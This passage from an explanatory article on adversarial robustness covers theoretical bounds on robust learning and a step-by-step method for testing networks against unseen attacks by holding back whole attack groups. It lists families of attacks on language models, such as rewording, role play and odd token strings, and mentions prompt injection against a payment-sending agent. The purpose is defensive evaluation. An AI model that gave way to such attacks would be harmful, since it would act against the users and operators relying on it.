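We can see why voting helps if we leave out one training example, run the whole procedure on the rest and attack the example left out, then repeat this for every example. They prove that if a perfect classifier exists, at most 60d of these tests can fail, however large the training set is. If d is 10 and there are 60,000 examples, at most 600 tests fail, or 1%.

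The method isn't yet practical. In its exact form, it trains on every possible subset and assumes each training run finds the best classifier. Large neural networks also have such a high VC dimension that the bound is of little use for estimating how many photographs they need.

The result is consistent with earlier evidence that robustness requires more data. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues constructed a task that a classifier can learn from a single example, but learning it robustly takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the hardest tasks in ordinary learning with the hardest in robust learning, so an easy task can still become much harder when robustness is required.

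The learner must also be given the exact set of changes the attacker can make, so the bound does not cover attacks outside that set, however many examples the developer collects.

### How to test for unseen attacks

A developer can estimate how a network will do against future attacks by treating some known ones as if nobody had discovered them yet:

1. **Group the attacks by what they change.** For images, the groups might be limited pixel changes, warps and rotations, colour changes, and objects or weather laid over the picture. For language models, they might be rewordings, translations, role play and strings of odd tokens.
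2. **Hold back whole groups.** An ℓ2 attack is too close to an ℓ∞ attack to count as unseen. Use one held-back group to choose settings and save another for the final test. Kaufmann and colleagues divide their attacks in this way, with eight for the main test and eleven that developers may use for tuning.
3. **Search afresh against the finished network.** Run every attack at several sizes, include one that uses no gradients, and try combinations across groups. Then look for new versions of the attacks that were in the training, since this is where the Go defences failed.
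4. **Report the worst group next to the average.** Give clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attacks too, so that readers can see how far protection carries over.
5. **Change which group is held back, if there is enough computation.** If k groups were a random sample of all possible groups, a new one would be worse than all of them with a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), or one in six for five groups. Real attackers look for weak points, so the true risk is higher.
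6. **Prepare the update before release.** Decide who looks for new attacks, how quickly a corrected version can replace the current one, and what the system may do in the meantime. An agent that has to ask before sending money does less harm when an injection works.
7. **Replace each group that enters the training.** Once a developer has trained on snow and fog, accuracy under snow no longer measures robustness to unseen attacks, and the next test needs a group that the network has not met.
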